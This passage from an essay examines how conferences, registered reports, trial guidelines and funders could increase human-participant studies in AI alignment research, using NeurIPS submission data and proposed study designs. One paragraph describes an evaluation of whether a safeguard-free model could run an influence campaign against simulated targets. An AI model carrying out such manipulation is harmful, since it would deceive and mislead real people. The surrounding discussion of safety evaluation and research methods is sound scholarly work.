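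Companies sometimes release large studies of their users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two on emotional use of ChatGPT. One analysed more than 3 million conversations automatically and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The other, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

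These studies are strong evidence that companies sometimes investigate uncomfortable questions. Few outsiders could have done the same work, because only OpenAI had the conversations. The studies don't show how often companies investigate such questions, since nobody outside knows how many similar studies remain unpublished. Journals and regulators could find out if companies had to register user studies before running them, as drug companies must register many clinical trials.

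A company may also use simulated people where real ones would be more informative. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range it associates with a higher risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and because the targets were simulated. Running a covert campaign against real people would be unethical, but researchers could show messages from the simulated campaign to consenting volunteers, measure whether they changed their minds, and tell them the truth afterwards.

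## Whether changing venue rules changes what gets studied

If a lack of credit keeps alignment researchers from studying people, a conference that starts to reward such studies should receive more of them. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and widened it in 2026 to cover evaluation in general, including user studies.

### The datasets and benchmarks track

NeurIPS created the track for work on datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods, which it says often did not fit traditional papers on algorithms. The yearly totals come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

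| Year | Track submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 987 | |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 84% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 10% |

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, so the newer track had 8.5 per cent of the two combined. The faster the conference was growing anyway, the less of the newer track's rise since 2023 the track itself could explain. General growth would account for about half of that rise if main-track submissions rose by half over those two years, and for nearly all of it if they doubled. Some of the remaining papers would probably otherwise have gone to the main track or to other conferences. The track may have had a larger effect in its first two years, when it grew from nothing, but some of those papers might also have been submitted elsewhere without it.

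In 2024, the NeurIPS datasets track accepted 25.3 per cent of submissions and the main track 25.8 per cent, so leniency doesn't explain that year's surge. Authors may have preferred reviewers who treated a dataset as a contribution in its own right. Growth slowed in 2025, when NeurIPS began to require authors to host their data on lasting public sites and describe it in a standard format. The extra work may have deterred some authors, or the supply of dataset papers without a suitable venue may have run low.

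The datasets and benchmarks track shows that researchers will submit a neglected kind of work if a prestigious venue invites it. In 2025, 84 per cent of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets. But the track can't explain why human studies are so rare elsewhere, because Silva and Oduro left such tracks out of their count and still found very few human studies among safety papers. At most, the track supplied some of the benchmarks that those papers used.

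### What changed in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) defined evaluation to include user studies, red-teaming and qualitative research as well as benchmarks when it renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) names user studies and red-teaming as examples of what it wants, and tells authors they need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. It also welcomes negative results, and in its answers to authors' questions NeurIPS (2026) mentions failures in human-computer interaction as one kind. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so a team that finds that a chatbot doesn't help its users can publish that result as a full NeurIPS paper.

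Authors also choose one of eight contribution types, including "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation". For this type, NeurIPS tells reviewers to assess how rigorous the study is and how clearly the authors describe their participants and tasks. A paper can count as original if it offers new insight into the limits of human evaluators' judgment, which is close to what Irving and Askell wanted researchers to study. These instructions may stop reviewers from rejecting a sound trial because its method is old or its subject belongs to another field, but they don't shorten the trial. The track also keeps the main track's timetable, including the five days for a first reply, and authors can't switch tracks after submitting.

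Reviewers of this type must check that authors have provided IRB accreditation "or equivalent institutional documentation" and confirmed that they paid all participants fairly. These checks protect participants, and they may reassure researchers who already have an ethics board that reviewers will take their work seriously. Independent researchers and staff at small non-profits may have no institution to issue this documentation. The main track accepts informal equivalents, but a reviewer could easily read the word "institutional" as ruling them out. Authors can't get approval after reading the reviews, because ethics boards approve studies before they begin.

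The rule could have the greatest effect on red-teaming, which falls under the same contribution type and which companies and independent researchers often do without ethics approval. The effect depends largely on how strictly reviewers apply the rule. The guidelines tell reviewers to reject a software tool paper that comes without code unless the authors have a convincing reason, but they don't specify a penalty for missing ethics documents. They also don't define fair pay or explain how to treat volunteers. Bo and colleagues paid none of the experts in their survey, so a reviewer applying the check to a similar study would have to decide whether paying nothing was fair. NeurIPS could reduce this uncertainty by accepting a signed opinion from any qualified outside ethics body and announcing this a year ahead.

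NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many papers it received or accepted under the new type. Its October newsletter (NeurIPS (2026)) includes figures for tutorials and journal papers but none for this track. In December, the track received three of the nine NeurIPS paper awards, one best paper and two runners-up (NeurIPS (2026)). That is a large share for a track that had less than a tenth of submissions a year earlier, although it partly reflects how NeurIPS divides awards between tracks. The awards also don't show that studies with participants are gaining prestige, because evaluation papers often have no participants.

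### Checklists

The NeurIPS checklist is an older and milder measure. The version that Beygelzimer and colleagues completed for their own study of peer review includes a question about whether authors described any risks to participants, with links to IRB approvals where applicable. This question doesn't make a study easier to run, but it may lead authors to report approval they already have or to seek it next time. McKee's finding that NeurIPS papers reported ethical review far more often than AAAI papers is consistent with this, though the two conferences differ in other ways. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection, which encourages honesty but weakens the pressure to comply.

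The 2025 track provides better evidence that compulsory rules work. Authors had to describe each dataset in Croissant, a format that software can read. In the first round of submissions, 11.9 per cent lacked licence information and fewer than 1 per cent lacked a dataset name. Few submissions used an optional extension that covered how authors had collected the data and what biases it might contain. In 2026, NeurIPS required reviewers to check for the extension in new datasets. But filling in a few more fields takes far less effort than running a trial, so this evidence supports rules about reporting more than rules about what to study.

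### Acceptance before results

In a registered report, authors submit their question, hypotheses and methods before they collect data, and reviewers then decide whether to accept the paper, whatever it finds. Ordinary preregistration may involve only a time-stamped public plan that nobody reviews, although *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" for both practices. In results-blind review, authors finish the study first, and reviewers judge the paper with its results hidden. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends results-blind review for research on search and recommendation systems.

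Both results-blind review and registered reports prevent reviewers from favouring exciting findings, but only a registered report tells authors whether their work will count before they have done most of it. This could change the credit calculation a great deal. Suppose a ten-month user study takes two months to design and eight to run and write up, and has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Under ordinary review, the team spends all ten months before it learns the decision, and earns 0.025 units of credit a month. With a registered report, it spends the last eight months only if reviewers accept the plan:

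expected months = 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4

credit per month = 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625

That equals the rate for the four-month benchmark in the earlier example, even though the study is no shorter and no more likely to be accepted. The calculation assumes that the team drops rejected plans and does other work while it waits. If the team were instead idle for three months per decision, the rate would fall to about 0.036, which is still higher than under ordinary review.

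*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that registered reports have helped psychologists counter publication bias and publish more null findings. But psychologists already studied people, so their experience can't show whether registered reports would persuade researchers in another field to start studying them.

Machine learning has tried something similar on a small scale. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops on pre-registration at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, but a workshop paper usually brings less credit than one in the main proceedings. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argue that registered reports could provide "firmer grounds for slow science" in language processing. Registered reports need two rounds of review, which are hard to fit around an annual deadline,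 so a journal that accepts papers all year would suit them better. The model named in a plan might also be obsolete by the time recruitment starts, so authors would need a rule for choosing one, such as using the developer's default version on the first day of recruitment.

### Standards for trials and for alignment claims

Technical researchers told Bo and colleagues that they were often unsure how to run human studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, addresses this with 33 guidelines. Many deal with problems that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described, such as models that change during a trial. The paper also includes a template for stating a result, with blanks for the population, type of AI access, effect size, comparison and period. A reviewer who has never run a trial could use the template to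 spot a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

Following the guidelines would make many trials more expensive. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about cause and effect. In the earlier example, where flattery raised refusals to apologise from 50 to 60 per cent, this would increase the sample from 770 people to about 1,300. The guidelines also ask researchers to plan for differences between subgroups. Detecting that flattery affected experienced users ten points more than novices would take roughly four times as many people, or about 5,200. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will find the demands hard to meet. They also warn that following only some of them may not work, because many depend on each other, and that nobody has yet tested whether the whole set improves research.

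Evidence from other fields is mixed. The paper cites findings that journals requiring authors to share data publish more reproducible results. Medical researchers have widely adopted CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials, but the paper cites reviews that found many medical studies had small samples, no randomisation or too little transparency.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a broader code with eight principles, including independent verification and routine red-teaming. Navaie would apply stricter requirements to claims when more depends on them. Speculative work needs little more than clear labelling, while research that a company uses to justify releasing a model should meet all eight principles. He recognises that a laboratory acting alone would take on a burden that its competitors avoided, so he wants conferences to require compliance before accepting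 papers that make important safety claims. He also suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results.

The code does not specifically require data from people, and it could make benchmarks more attractive because their results are easier to verify independently. There is also no evidence yet that the code would change what researchers do. Navaie scored eight well-known papers against it, and a second person scored three of them with broadly similar results, which suggests only that people can apply the scoring scheme fairly consistently. Navaie proposes testing the code's effect by having a venue, funder or laboratory adopt it for one group of projects and comparing them with a group under existing rules.

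### Funding calls and IASEAI

Funders can pay for participants directly, which no conference rule does. Bo and colleagues recommend that funders budget for the higher cost of human research. They also argue that a call for technical proposals may discourage people from writing other kinds. Their examples include OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. One interviewee who reviews grants saw promising movement towards funding sociotechnical work. No one has measured whether a call's wording affects what people propose. A funder could test this cheaply by randomly assigning university departments to receive one of two versions of a call, only one of which names user studies as eligible, and comparing how many proposals include participants.

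IASEAI, the association whose conference supplied most of Bo and colleagues' sample, addresses the separation between fields by bringing technical researchers together with people who know how to run human studies. This could help with the shortage of collaborators. Interviewees valued such venues, but one felt that IASEAI still leaned towards AI safety because safety groups "have money and presence", and another thought that the attempts to bring the fields together had not quite worked that year. Nobody has yet counted the joint studies that began at its meetings.

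### How a mandate could produce token studies

A venue could require human participants in every paper that makes a claim about users. Bo and colleagues warn that such a mandate would encourage human-washing if researchers lacked the training and support to run these studies well. If any study with people satisfied the rule, a two-week study with twenty raters would count as much toward acceptance as a proper trial that took months.

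The current NeurIPS checks wouldn't prevent this. A preference test with twenty fairly paid raters and a letter from an ethics board would pass both, even if it revealed little about the paper's claim. The only other safeguard is the reviewers' general judgment of quality, and they may not know what to look for. After the 2025 meeting, NeurIPS acknowledged that the track's pool of reviewers lacked diversity and expertise in some subjects.

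Navaie proposes several defences against empty compliance with his code. Venues would audit a random sample of accepted papers, choose some important claims by lottery for independent checking, and keep a public channel for corrections. Authors would disclose any access to models that other researchers lack. Random selection prevents authors from steering inspectors towards their best work. These measures would catch invented participants or altered data, but human-washing usually involves neither. An auditor might confirm that all twenty of a study's raters existed without noticing that twenty were too few.

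A better safeguard would link the study to the claim. Authors could state the smallest effect that their study had a good chance of detecting. A preference test with twenty raters, for example, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real preference only if the split is about 80 to 20 or wider. Reviewers without statistical training could then see that the test would often miss weaker preferences. Venues could also let authors withdraw a claim about users instead of testing it. A paper that originally promised "safer conversations for users" could report fewer flattering replies, which its benchmark did measure. Readers would lose no useful information, and authors would not have to recruit twenty people just to satisfy a rule.

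Bo and colleagues put more weight on preparation. They recommend clear guidance on ethics applications, joint supervision by people from different fields, and AI safety fellowships with places for human research. These measures are slow, but they address the lack of skill that makes token studies likely.

### Measuring the effect of the 2026 rules

A raw count of user studies before and after the change would mostly reflect the conference's growth. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report 7,896 main-track papers for 2026, about 50% more than the 5,290 NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

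A sound comparison would use shares and include a conference that had not changed its rules, such as ICLR:

1. Researchers draw random samples of papers from the NeurIPS track and from ICLR, for 2023 to 2025 and for 2026 to 2028.
2. They read each paper in full without knowing its year or venue, and record whether it has new data from people, of what kind, and whether those data support its claims.
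3. They subtract the change at ICLR from the change at NeurIPS. If the share of papers with human data rose from 6 to 11 per cent in the track and from 6 to 8 per cent at ICLR, the estimated effect would be three percentage points.
4. They also count human studies at CHI and FAccT and among preprints, to see whether authors have started new work or only moved it.

The results for 2026 would be especially useful for the last step. The announcement came shortly before the May deadline, so hardly anyone could have designed, run and written up a ten-month study in response. An increase that year would mostly consist of studies already under way. Studies prompted by the rule would start to appear in 2027.

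A study would need about 2,500 papers in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point effect. If the track accepts around 500 papers a year, collecting 2,500 accepted papers would take five years. Using all submissions would cut this to little more than a year, but NeurIPS keeps rejected papers private unless their authors agree to release them. It could publish anonymous totals for each contribution type, including how many papers failed the ethics check, broken down by whether their authors worked at universities. A high failure rate among independent researchers would show that the rule was excluding some of the people NeurIPS had invited, but the totals would not count people who read the guidelines and never submitted.

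Different patterns would support different explanations for the shortage.

| Pattern from 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More human studies in the track, fewer elsewhere, and no rise in the total | The rule moved existing work |
| A rise in the total, mainly from people who had run such studies before | Too little credit had held them back |
| A rise in the total, mainly from machine-learning researchers new to such studies | They had thought the work belonged to another field |
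| A rise made up mostly of small rating studies | Authors were adding token participants |
| No rise anywhere | Time and money were the main obstacles, or researchers still thought benchmarks sufficient |
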